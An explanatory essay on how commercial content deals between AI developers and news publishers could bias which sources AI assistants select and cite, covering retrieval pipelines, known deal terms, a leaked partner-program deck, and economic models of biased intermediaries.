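# How commercial content deals could skew what AI assistants tell users

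## From a question to a cited answer, and where content deals come in

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in prose, often after searching the web, and link to some of the pages they used. Some of their developers pay publishers, or compensate them in other ways, for the use of their content. Such a contract is a content deal, and the publisher is the developer's partner. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) names fourteen publisher partners, including the Associated Press, Le Monde, News Corp and the Financial Times.

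An assistant draws on a handful of pages out of a great many, and its developer has commercial ties to the publishers of some of them. If those ties affect which pages the assistant selects, its answers may rely on partners for reasons unrelated to quality. But even if partners appear in answers more often than other publishers, the deals may not be the cause, because the publishers on OpenAI's list are large and well known and would probably turn up often anyway.

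### How many people rely on assistants for search and news

These answers now reach a very large audience. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's search volume is roughly one-fifth of Google's and that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier. The search figure counts only requests that trigger a web search. The ratio is still rough, because the news report of the claim gives no source for the Google figure, as Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under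 the DSA*.

News is a much smaller part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. The weekly figure was 17% in the youngest group. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is, so assistants can influence how people regard publishers as well as which ones they see.

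Most users never visit the source, so they see only what the assistant's answer includes. Shi and colleagues followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, against 31.1% of Google queries. The gap overstates the difference somewhat, because a session and a query are different units and some ChatGPT sessions involve no web search at all. People who use chatbots for news may well click more often. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, in markets where only 9% use chatbots for news. That would be nearly half of those users, if their self-reports are accurate.

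### From the question to the links

Suppose the bridge in Eastmoor, an invented town, closed in November, and a resident asks an assistant when it will reopen. Three sources have covered the closure: the county highways office's website, a free local paper called the *Eastmoor Courier*, and a large national paper called the *National Ledger*.

The model first decides whether to search. It can answer many questions from its training on a very large body of text, but that knowledge stops at a certain date. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and facts about organisations that may have changed. It responds directly to small talk, creative writing requests and questions about established science. The bridge question requires a search.

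Next the model writes search queries, which can differ a lot from what the user typed. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025". If the user has memory switched on, ChatGPT can also include saved facts about them in the query. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and some comparisons take ten or more. For the bridge, one query might be "Eastmoor bridge reopening date", and a second might add the name of the county. The wording already matters, because a query that included "National Ledger" would return mostly results from the *Ledger*.

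The search returns a list, and each entry can contain little text. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack*, written by a co-founder of the marketing consultancy RESONEO, draws on 1,200 ChatGPT answers that the firm captured in July 2026. In that data, an entry from OpenAI's own index consisted of the page's address, its full title and about 200 characters of text. For the *Ledger*, the model might therefore have only a headline and a sentence or two.

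ChatGPT can also open a page and read it, though it seldom does. OpenAI's documentation for programmers lists searching, opening a page and finding something within a page as separate actions. It says page opening is supported in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) reports that ChatGPT retrieved roughly 58,000 addresses, promoted 7,600 of them to sources, cited 5,000 in the text of an answer, and opened 760, or about one in 76. OpenAI changes the product often, so the exact numbers will date quickly, but they show that retrieving a page, reading it and citing it are separate events, and that ChatGPT does most of its selecting on the basis of very little text.

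The model then writes the answer and attaches citations, which are the sources the answer names or links to. Google says its Gemini models tie each source to a specific part of the answer. In its example, about the Euro 2024 football championship, the sentence on Spain's win over England links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence on Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA, the sport's European governing body. Some citations seem to come from outside the search. Search Engine Land describes links in ChatGPT's answers that matched no search result and almost always led to the home pages of well-known sites. The author guesses that the model recalled them from training.

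The last step is to display the sources. ChatGPT may put links in the text, and a Sources button opens a list of the cited pages along with other relevant links. Programmers who use Gemini through its API, which connects it to other companies' software, receive the citations as data and decide how to show them. Two products built on the same model can therefore present the same sources differently.

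### Where a deal could act

A deal could affect a model before anyone asks it a question. Some contracts include a training licence, which allows content to be used to train a model. A model trained on the *Ledger*'s archive might repeat facts from it without a link, or might be more likely to name the paper as a source. Either effect would be hard to trace to a contract.

A display licence is permission to retrieve, summarise or quote content in answers. One contract can grant both licences, but a training licence alone gives the *Ledger* no claim to appear in an answer about the bridge. When The Atlantic announced its agreement with OpenAI in 2024, it promised that "queries that surface The Atlantic will include attribution and a link", as Nieman Lab reported. The German publisher Axel Springer had announced much the same. The Atlantic's promise covers how its articles are credited and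 linked once they surface, not whether the deal makes them surface more often.

A deal could next affect what content the assistant can access. At launch, ChatGPT search drew on outside search providers and on what OpenAI called "content provided directly by our partners". The *Ledger* might provide full articles from behind its paywall, while the *Courier* depends on a crawler, a program that visits websites and collects their pages. Any publisher can make its site eligible for ChatGPT search without a deal by letting in OpenAI's crawler, but a partner may supply much more than a crawler can collect.

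A content deal could also affect ranking, the order in which results reach the model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" and that it guarantees nobody a place, but its help page does not list the factors. If a developer gave partners a bonus at this stage, the *Ledger* would be near the top of the list before the model had processed any of it, and users would have no way to notice.

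The model still has to choose from the list. A developer could bias that choice deliberately, through standing instructions or extra training, or unintentionally. For example, if the *Ledger*'s entry holds a full article and the *Courier*'s holds 200 characters, the model may cite the *Ledger* more just because its entry offers more to quote.

The display of sources could still favor a partner after the citations have been chosen. A partner might get a logo, a longer quotation or the first position in the list, while its rivals get only a link.

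### Partner preference and harmful skew

Partner preference exists when an assistant selects or displays a partner's content more than it would the same content, for the same question, without the deal. Suppose the *Ledger*'s bridge story would appear in 30 of every 100 answers without a deal and appears in 45 with one. The preference is then 15 percentage points. If the *Courier* appears in only 10 of every 100 answers, that does not affect the figure, because the *Courier* is a different paper with different pages. Whether an assistant has such a preference is hard to settle, mainly because an outsider can observe the gap between the two papers but not the gap between the *Ledger* with a deal and the *Ledger* without one.

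The definition is deliberately wide. If the assistant cites an article that it could read only because of the deal, that counts as partner preference, even though many users would welcome the citation.

Harmful skew is partner preference that leaves the user with a worse answer than the best one the assistant could have put together from the sources it could reach. An answer is not judged worse for leaving out a fact that none of those sources contains.

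The bridge example shows that partner preference can occur without harming the user. Suppose first that the *Ledger* and the *Courier* both report, correctly, that the bridge will reopen on 14 March. The assistant would have cited the *Courier*, but because of a deal it cites the *Ledger*. This is partner preference, and the *Courier* may lose a reader, but the resident still gets the right date.

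Now suppose the *Ledger*'s story is two weeks old and gives the end of February, while the county posted the new date yesterday. The assistant relies on the *Ledger* because it ranks big national papers highly, and it would have done so without a contract. The resident gets a wrong date that the assistant could have avoided, but partner preference didn't cause the error.

The previous case becomes harmful skew if the deal moves the stale *Ledger* story up so that it displaces the county's notice, which the assistant would otherwise have used. The resident reads the same wrong date with the same link beside it, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the answer alone.

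The two yardsticks can also give different results. Without the deal, the assistant might have relied on a forum post that said June. The *Ledger*'s February is closer to the truth, so in that case the deal has improved the answer. It is still harmful skew by the definition above, because the assistant favoured a partner over the county's notice, a better source that it could reach. The stricter yardstick seems preferable, though a critic might fairly object that the deal has hurt nobody here. It measures whether users get the best available answer, and an assistant can fall well short of that while doing slightly better than it used to.

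### How a content deal differs from an advertisement

When a supplier advertises, it pays for attention. ChatGPT has shown ads to users of its free tier and of Go, a low-cost plan, since February 2026, first in the United States and by August also in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Each ad is labelled and appears below the answer, and when several are eligible, advertisers' bids help determine which comes first (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

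In a content deal, unlike in advertising, the developer is the one who pays. It buys material from the publisher for the answer itself, which OpenAI calls the "organic answer" to distinguish it from ads. The worry that whoever pays most gets shown most therefore doesn't carry over directly, since the *Ledger* has paid nothing. If the developer favours it, there must be another motive, perhaps the way the contract calculates the fee or a wish to keep a supplier happy.

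The usual safeguard of keeping ads separate from answers does not work for licensed articles either. OpenAI can separate an ad because the answer is complete without it, whereas a licensed article is part of the material used to produce the answer. OpenAI's promise that advertisers cannot influence responses does not cover the publishers it pays, and when it explains citations and the Sources list to users, it mentions no mark that distinguishes partners' links from others.

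## What the deals between AI developers and publishers contain

The parties rarely publish these contracts, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements, executives' remarks and leaks. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly known deals for AI data, 26 of them for news, and found a price for only 16. Announcements are also publicity, and companies could leave out a clause about ranking, so an announcement that doesn't mention a promise of prominence is weak evidence that the contract has none.

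### What the publishers license

OpenAI's first news deal, signed with the Associated Press (AP) in July 2023, centred on training. Fortune (2023) quoted Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies and computer science at Northwestern University, as saying that the deal gave OpenAI a trove of training material and a hedge in case lawsuits cut off its access to such material. ChatGPT search launched more than a year later, so the AP's place in a list of sources was hardly an issue at the time.

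Axel Springer's deal, five months later, also covered ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT users would receive summaries of "selected global news content" from titles including Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, with attribution and links to the full articles. The summaries could draw on articles that readers normally pay for, and OpenAI could also use the publisher's content for training. The public wording, that users "will receive" summaries, could mean only that ChatGPT can show them when a question calls for them, or it could mean that OpenAI must show a certain amount, which would be a promise of prominence.

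According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), News Corp gave OpenAI permission to display its journalism in response to users' questions and "to enhance its products". That phrase is broad enough to include training, though the announcement never uses the word. OpenAI gets current and archived material from The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Sun, the New York Post, The Australian and others, but nothing from News Corp's other businesses. News Corp also agreed to share "journalistic expertise" to help keep standards high across OpenAI's products, so it advises the company that decides how to treat rival publishers' articles.

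As announced, the Guardian's deal is the narrowest of the three. OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT users would get "extended summaries" of the Guardian's reporting, with attribution and links, and did not mention training. The Guardian would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, to its staff. OpenAI did not say whether the Guardian pays for the software or receives it as part of the payment for its content. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's partnerships generally cover both the display of content in ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's technology. Many partners are therefore customers as well as suppliers, and where the developer pays partly in software, a deal's reported value is not all cash.

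Nearly every announcement mentions attribution and links, but partners may not get much more of either than other publishers do. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice-president for media partnerships, listed proper citation and "as many link-out experiences as possible" among the "core non-negotiables" of ChatGPT search in general (Arnould, 2026, *OpenAI’s 2026*). OpenAI does not promise a number of visits in any of the three announcements. In June 2026, Shetty told publishers that he did not see traffic as the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT search (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*).

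Exclusivity seems to be rare. Fortune (2023) reported that Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI is not exclusive. News Corp and Condé Nast have deals with both OpenAI and Meta, and the AP has sold to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is good for users, since no developer has exclusive access to these publishers' work. The overlap also makes it harder to tell whether a deal affects a newspaper's appearances in an assistant's answers, because researchers may struggle to find an assistant for comparison whose developer doesn't pay the newspaper.

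### How developers calculate the payment

A flat fee stays the same however often the assistant uses the content. Jia and colleagues list the AP's first deal with OpenAI as a two-year flat-fee contract, and they found no public sign that OpenAI's payments to News Corp, Axel Springer or Dotdash Meredith (since renamed People Inc.) rise with use. The best-known price is for the News Corp deal. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) gives it as $250 million over five years, while *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) gives a reported value of more than $250 million. Neither figure is confirmed, because OpenAI and News Corp did not include a price in their announcement.

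Meta has bought at least some of its access to publishers' content for a flat fee. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, has called his company's agreement with Meta a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in March 2026 that Meta had signed a three-year deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year. "Up to" suggests that some of the money is conditional, possibly on how much Meta uses the articles. Davies notes that Meta's partners have disclosed little about how their deals work.

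A per-use fee rises each time the assistant retrieves, cites or shows the content. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed a usage-based deal in 2026 that lets Amazon use its content for the Nova model and the Alexa assistant, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. This matters for skew because an additional Mirror article in an answer may cost Amazon something, depending on how the contract defines a use, while an additional People Inc. article costs Meta nothing in fees.

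That definition greatly affects how much AI developers pay. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research by the firm AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves ends up in its answers. A publisher paid per citation gets nothing for the other 85%, although, as Pachal points out, a page can influence an answer without being cited. Even so, the market has been moving toward payment for content used in answers. Cloudflare, which provides network services to many websites, first helped publishers charge AI companies for each visit by a crawler. In July 2026 it switched to payment when content contributes to an answer, with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners. Pachal reports that Google and Microsoft are testing similar models.

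Google's AI partners are the hardest to list because a publisher may receive money from Google for several things at once. Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025 but did not call them licences. Tobitt says Google described them as building on existing commercial partnerships, which mostly fall under Google News Showcase, an older scheme that pays publishers for news. The AP's January 2025 agreement to supply a real-time feed for Gemini is much closer to the deals OpenAI signs. The Media Copilot also mentions a $100 million licensing arrangement between Google and The New York Times that has attracted little discussion.

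Some developers have shared revenue instead of paying a set price. When Perplexity, an AI search company, began paying publishers in 2024, it offered them a double-digit percentage of advertising revenue, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Tobitt reports that Perplexity has since removed ads over concerns that they damage trust, which leaves no advertising revenue to share. Perplexity has also licensed content directly. Its 2025 agreement with Gannett covers USA Today and more than 200 local newspapers, Jurcys and Fenwick write. ProRata, a smaller company, has promised publishers half of the advertising revenue from answers that use their work, but Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that as far as he knows they haven't received any money yet. Microsoft also had revenue-sharing agreements with some publishers by October 2024, when it launched Copilot Daily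 and named several authorised content sources for the feature, according to MediaPost's *SearchGPT To Integrate Into ChatGPT By End Of Year*.

OpenAI has turned down most of these models. Shetty said in January 2026 that it was not exploring content marketplaces or payment for crawling. In June he said OpenAI would not "at this point" share the revenue from ads that appear next to publishers' content.

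In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses the work of many publishers at once. Yahoo uses the license for its AI search engine, Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee that grows with revenue, and that the collective pays publishers according to how their content is used. According to the excerpt that Deck (2026) published at Nieman Lab, the formula takes into account whether Scout retrieves the content, displays it or credits the publisher.

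Under this arrangement, a change in ranking can affect what each publisher receives without changing what the developer owes. Suppose, to simplify, that Yahoo owes $100,000 for a month and the collective divides all of it by number of citations. If the *National Ledger* has 600 citations and the *Eastmoor Courier* has 400, they receive $60,000 and $40,000. If Scout then changes its ranking and 100 citations move from the *Courier* to the *Ledger*, the *Ledger* gets $70,000, the *Courier* gets $30,000, and Yahoo still owes $100,000. Usage-based payouts to publishers therefore don't always mean that the developer pays per use.

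### The leaked deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program

The most direct evidence that a developer has offered prominence to partners is a leaked pitch deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program, which the advertising trade magazine Adweek reported on in May 2024. Adweek also spoke to four people in the industry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*. The programme was open only to "select, high-quality editorial partners". According to The Decoder, its members included the AP, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Le Monde and Dotdash Meredith.

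According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*, members would provide their current articles and archives in return for "priority placement" and "richer brand expression" in conversations, along with more prominent links. The formats included links that show the publisher's brand when the user hovers over them, and quotations within the answer. Part of the payment would vary. The Decoder describes incentives that depend on the number of views, and Swipe Insight refers to "display success", a measure of how many users engage with the content. If OpenAI's signed contracts kept this variable payment, they are not purely flat-fee deals, and the list of flat fees that Jia and colleagues drew from public sources is incomplete.

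According to the deck, OpenAI wanted the programme to encourage people to use ChatGPT like a browser, to look things up online and follow links. It estimated that about a quarter of users were already doing this and expected that most eventually would. Adweek's sources said that the deals were mainly about access to the latest content.

OpenAI confirmed to Adweek that it had held "productive conversations" and formed partnerships with many publishers, but it said the leaked material contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". OpenAI did not specify in that reply which items it disputed, so it is unclear whether priority placement was one of them.

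The deck seems to be good evidence that OpenAI, or at least the team that courted publishers, was at some point willing to offer better placement in exchange for content. It is much weaker evidence about what ChatGPT does now. OpenAI may not have included the offer in its contracts, and its engineers may not have built everything the contracts promised. The deck also predates ChatGPT search by several months. "Priority placement" could mean that ChatGPT would choose partners' articles over others, or only that it would put a partner's link in a better position after choosing the article on other grounds. Both are forms of partner preference, but the first is much more likely to change the content of the answer.

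### What OpenAI has said about deals and ranking

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, it said the tool would not "preference" its publishing partners and that any website could choose to appear, as Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI brings search features to ChatGPT in challenge to Google*. OpenAI's Adam Fry put this slightly more weakly to The Verge, saying that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries". Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, quoted his remark the next day. Read strictly, "automatically" leaves room for a boost under certain conditions, such as for breaking news. But Fry was speaking in an interview, and the statement Ghaffary reported has no such qualifier.

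These are the clearest denials on record, and they contradict the deck if "priority placement" meant selection. They don't rule out every way a deal could affect answers. Ghaffary also reported that OpenAI had used feedback from its publisher partners on how the chatbot decides which articles are most relevant, and on the length of summaries and quotations. A ranking rule that partners helped to write could apply equally to all publishers and still favour those like the partners. For instance, if large newspapers persuaded OpenAI to value a long record of original reporting, the *Ledger* would gain an advantage over the *Courier* even if the system gave partners no bonus. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a promise not to favour partners as such would not prevent it.

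Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute, told Poynter that it "should not be surprising" if ChatGPT linked mostly to OpenAI's publishing partners, because this was probably part of the deals, which also let OpenAI display news without attracting more lawsuits. He was inferring this from the parties' interests, and in the same email he warned against relying on anecdotes about which sites ChatGPT links to.

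OpenAI's later statements address eligibility more than ranking. When it announced a partnership with the news site Axios in January 2025, OpenAI said that its deals let ChatGPT search feature "select summaries and excerpts" from trusted outlets, and that users could also discover news from any publication that chose to take part. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT "will highlight" The Washington Post's journalism on politics, global affairs, business and technology. This is the closest any of these announcements comes to a public promise of prominence, though "highlight" may just be promotional wording. OpenAI's help page for site owners, *Publishers and Developers*, covers how to become eligible but not whether a contract affects a site's position.

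The case that deals don't affect ranking at OpenAI depends largely on a statement the company made in 2024 about a product it has changed many times since. I would not dismiss that statement, because OpenAI would have a lot to lose if an employee or a court case later showed that it had broken a flat public denial. But the evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI repeated the denial for the current product and said whether it covers how content is displayed as well as how it is selected.

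### Who gets a deal and who doesn't

At a news industry congress in June 2026, the moderator told Shetty that most of the publishers in the room had no deal with OpenAI and might never get one. Shetty's reply, which Tobitt reports, is the fullest public account of how OpenAI chooses publishers. Before launching search, the company decided that it should have relationships with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each of its "priority markets", where many people already used ChatGPT. It also wanted publishers that were keen to build its technology into their own organisations. Shetty conceded that this probably described many of those listening, but said OpenAI had to be pragmatic about where to focus.

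A developer that wants only a few trusted publishers in each country will tend to pick famous ones, which its assistant would probably have cited often even without a deal.

Deals also vary by country. According to OpenAI, it signed its first Brazilian media partnership, with Grupo Folha and Grupo UOL, in 2026, when it already had partners in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Folha had been suing OpenAI, and the deal settled the case. Other publishers are still in court, including The New York Times, Ziff Davis, a coalition of Canadian news outlets and Alden Global Capital's local newspapers.

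Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are at the greatest disadvantage, because big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them. Local papers like the *Courier* are unlikely to get individual contracts, but a chain can bring its local titles in together, as Gannett did with Perplexity, and Yahoo's collective is open to publishers of all sizes. Shetty said in January that OpenAI still had work to do to understand local news. He expected personalisation to push ChatGPT towards "a diverse set of publishers", including niche ones, because an assistant that showed everyone the same few would not be very personal, but this prediction is not a contractual commitment.

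### How many deals there are, and how they are changing

Counts of these deals differ because they include different kinds of deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) lists 91 confirmed deals between AI companies and news publishers from 2023 to August 2026. Kelly had counted 99 content licensing deals by September, including some with companies outside news, such as the reviews site Yelp. Jurcys and Fenwick counted roughly 280 in April across all kinds of rightsholders. OpenAI alone has signed with 21 media groups, according to the marketing agency Foundation. One group can own dozens of titles, so there are considerably more partner websites than deals, but most publishers still have no deal.

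The deals have shifted from training towards use in answers. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while today it is the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50%. The drop may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Two AP contracts fit this shift. The AP sold OpenAI archive material for training in 2023, then sold Anthropic election data for immediate use in November 2026.

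In that second AP deal, Anthropic paid a digital news publisher for a licence for the first time, according to an Adweek report that Ehsan (2026) describes in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Neither party disclosed the price or the length of the contract. On election night, Claude users who asked for the latest polling data got current answers credited to the AP. The deal very probably changed which source users saw, because it supplied fresh data for those answers. Few users would object to this sort of partner preference.

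Yelp's new deal with OpenAI covers a button for requesting a quote as well as content, so a user who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp without leaving the answer. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with subscriptions, games and recipes on sale inside the answer. Appearing in an answer with these sales features could be worth far more to a partner than a citation.

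The big individual agreements seem to be slowing down. Pachal reported in late October 2026 that a publishing executive at a London event had said talks with AI companies had almost stopped. Pachal also reported that Katya Gorchinskaya, who runs a database of AI projects in newsrooms, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Publishers have begun to organise in response. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

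Pachal's "closed" is too strong, because the AP, Yahoo and Condé Nast deals all became public in the five weeks after Pachal wrote. Davies reports that Condé Nast's agreement with Meta became known because the publisher's departing chief executive mentioned it at a staff meeting. This suggests that the public counts miss some deals. Developers seem to have become choosier and now pay for content that serves a particular product. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. Meta is also taking its assistant, Muse, into new countries, where users will ask about local news, sport and politics. It has so far prepared by paying publishers there, including News Corp's British titles and Le Monde in France.

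## Why a platform might favour or avoid a partner in theory

A content deal changes what a developer earns or pays each time its assistant uses the partner's pages, which can give the developer an incentive to make the assistant use them more or less. Economists have studied similar incentives in video games, search engines, shopping malls and music streaming.

### Two-sided markets and who pays whom

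A two-sided market has two groups of customers who need each other and meet through a platform. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole give the example of video games. Players want a console with many games, and studios write for consoles with many players, so the console maker has to attract both. It treats players as a loss leader and makes its money from the studios, through royalties and fees for development kits. Operating system makers do the reverse and earn their money from computer users. In Rochet and Tirole's basic model of a monopoly platform, the sum of the two prices follows the ordinary monopoly formula, and the split between them depends on how strongly each side responds to price.

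Prices also depend on how many platforms each group uses, as Mark Armstrong showed in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006). When users join only one platform ("singlehome") and suppliers join several ("multihome"), economists call the result a competitive bottleneck. A supplier can reach a platform's users only through that platform, so the platform has a monopoly over access to them and charges suppliers a high price. Competition for users forces it to pass much of the profit on to users through low or zero prices.

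AI assistants seem to fit this description. ChatGPT has a free tier, many people probably rely on one assistant most of the time, and a publisher can appear in every assistant at once. Yet OpenAI pays publishers, whereas on the simplest reading of the model, publishers should be paying OpenAI for access to its 1.2 billion weekly users.

An assistant sends publishers far fewer readers than the size of its audience suggests. Shi and colleagues found that few ChatGPT sessions lead to a visit to an outside website. ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, described a 2026 experiment in which AI-generated answers replaced visits to outside sources without measurably improving users' experience. A publisher has little reason to pay to appear in an answer that people read instead of visiting its site.

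Many users can also be reached in other ways. Anderson, Foros and Kind (2018) extended a standard model of media competition to let people watch two channels or buy two magazines. Advertisers would then pay only for the extra value each platform provided, because they could reach some of the same people elsewhere. If the Eastmoor resident also uses Google and has the *Ledger*'s app on her phone, OpenAI has no monopoly on access to her.

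Even a true bottleneck doesn't always make suppliers pay. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018), in *Platform Competition*, derive the fee that each of two competing platforms charges a supplier when suppliers multihome and users singlehome:

fee = (a + c)/2 + (s − u)/4

Here a is what the supplier gains from joining even if it meets no users, c is the platform's cost of serving the supplier, s is what the supplier gains from access to all the users in the market, and u is what those users gain from the supplier's presence. Suppose a and c are zero, access to users is worth $2 million a year to a newspaper, and the newspaper's presence is worth $6 million a year to users. The fee is then (2 − 6)/4, or minus $1 million, so each platform pays the newspaper $1 million a year. Belleflamme and Peitz mention personal-computer software as a real market with this pattern. Most people rely on one operating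 system and most developers write for several, yet the system's owner charges developers little or nothing for access.

Payments to publishers are therefore compatible with the theory. But the model has a single fee for all suppliers, so it can't explain why OpenAI pays 21 media groups while other publishers appear without payment. It also assumes that a supplier that hasn't joined is absent, whereas an assistant can read many pages from publishers that have signed no deal.

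### Whether lawsuits and blocking explain the payments

One explanation for the selective payments is that large publishers have bargaining power, because they can sue developers and block their crawlers.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) links OpenAI's licensing to the lawsuits that authors and publishers brought against it in 2023. The order of events only partly supports this, since the AP and Axel Springer both signed before The New York Times sued at the end of December 2023. But OpenAI may well have expected such suits, and Diakopoulos described the AP deal as partly a hedge against them. Jia and colleagues marked several of the 73 deals they studied as involving litigation and concluded that the prospect of court action had shaped those deals. The clearest case is Folha, whose deal with OpenAI ended its lawsuit.

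The value of this threat depends on whether developers must compensate the creators whose work they use to train models, which the law has not settled. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, make this one of the two policy choices in their model of how creators and AI companies respond to copyright law over time. If courts decide that training requires no licence, publishers will lose much of their leverage, and developers will probably offer less when the current contracts expire.

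Blocking looks like a weaker threat. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists separate OpenAI crawlers for training and for fetching pages to answer questions, so a publisher can block one and allow the other. Large publishers lose traffic by blocking AI crawlers, according to the survey of earlier research in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026).

A publisher's threat is less credible if carrying it out would hurt the publisher. Carrying it out also does the developer little harm when other sources cover the same story. If the *Ledger* blocks OpenAI's crawlers, ChatGPT can still answer the bridge question from the county's notice or the *Courier*. The *Ledger* gets real leverage only from material that nobody else has, such as its investigations and archive.

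Blocking would hurt developers more if many good publishers did it together. *When Search Eats the Web* builds its model on that possibility, with the best publishers blocking first and the pages that remain available getting worse. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* similarly argues that AI systems need a constant supply of good human work and that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use. The Reuters Institute has described how publishers are trying to use that power through coalitions and national bargaining organisations.

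Even joint bargaining has a limit. *News Media Bargaining Codes* (2026) models a social media platform and a news website that compete for advertisers. The platform may voluntarily contribute to the cost of news, though less than would be best for society. If the state forces it to pay more than a certain amount, it can credibly threaten to drop news. An AI developer could probably make the same threat, since few of the questions people ask assistants are about news.

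Lawsuits therefore seem to explain the pattern of deals better than blocking does. Large publishers can afford to sue, and they are the ones with contracts. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told The European (2026) that the market for training licences remains largely limited to high-profile news sources and companies such as Getty Images that can assemble a lot of content. But a developer with no fear of lawsuits might have signed many of the same contracts, because well-known publishers also tend to have the content that developers most want, and large deals cost less to negotiate relative to their value. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) notes that lump-sum licences work well between two large parties but don't scale to the many small publishers.

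This argument doesn't imply that partners get more prominence. A publisher with a strong legal case can ask for money, better placement or both. Once OpenAI has settled, showing the publisher's articles more often doesn't make the settlement more secure.

### Models of intermediaries that misdirect users

In *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2011) studied why some intermediaries make people search more than they need to. Shopping malls, for example, usually place their biggest stores as far apart as possible so that shoppers walk past the others. The 2009 draft of the article models a monopoly intermediary that knows which of two stores each consumer would prefer and earns money from every visit. Each visit takes the consumer some effort. If the intermediary sends some people to the wrong store first, they make extra visits, but consumers anticipate this and some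 stop using the service.

Suppose 1,000 people use an honest intermediary, each visits one store, and the intermediary earns a cent per visit. It makes $10. Now suppose it sends half of its users to the wrong store first, and they then go on to the right one. Even if 200 people stop using the service, the remaining 800 make 1,200 visits, and the intermediary makes $12.

An assistant's developer has less to gain from this trick, because it usually earns nothing when a user reads a partner's article. But it faces the same trade-off between what it gains on each request and how many users it loses. In a follow-up paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Jullien and Hagiu conclude that platforms which charge consumers for access have a weaker incentive to divert them. That suggests OpenAI has less incentive to divert ChatGPT's subscribers than its free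 users, since it loses a monthly fee when a dissatisfied subscriber cancels.

De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, consider an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers. Some consumers can't observe what the sellers offer and rely on the intermediary's advice. In their model, bias is the share of these consumers whom the intermediary wrongly sends to its own seller. A seller with more customers gains more from any increase in its profit per customer, so the favoured seller tries to increase that profit.

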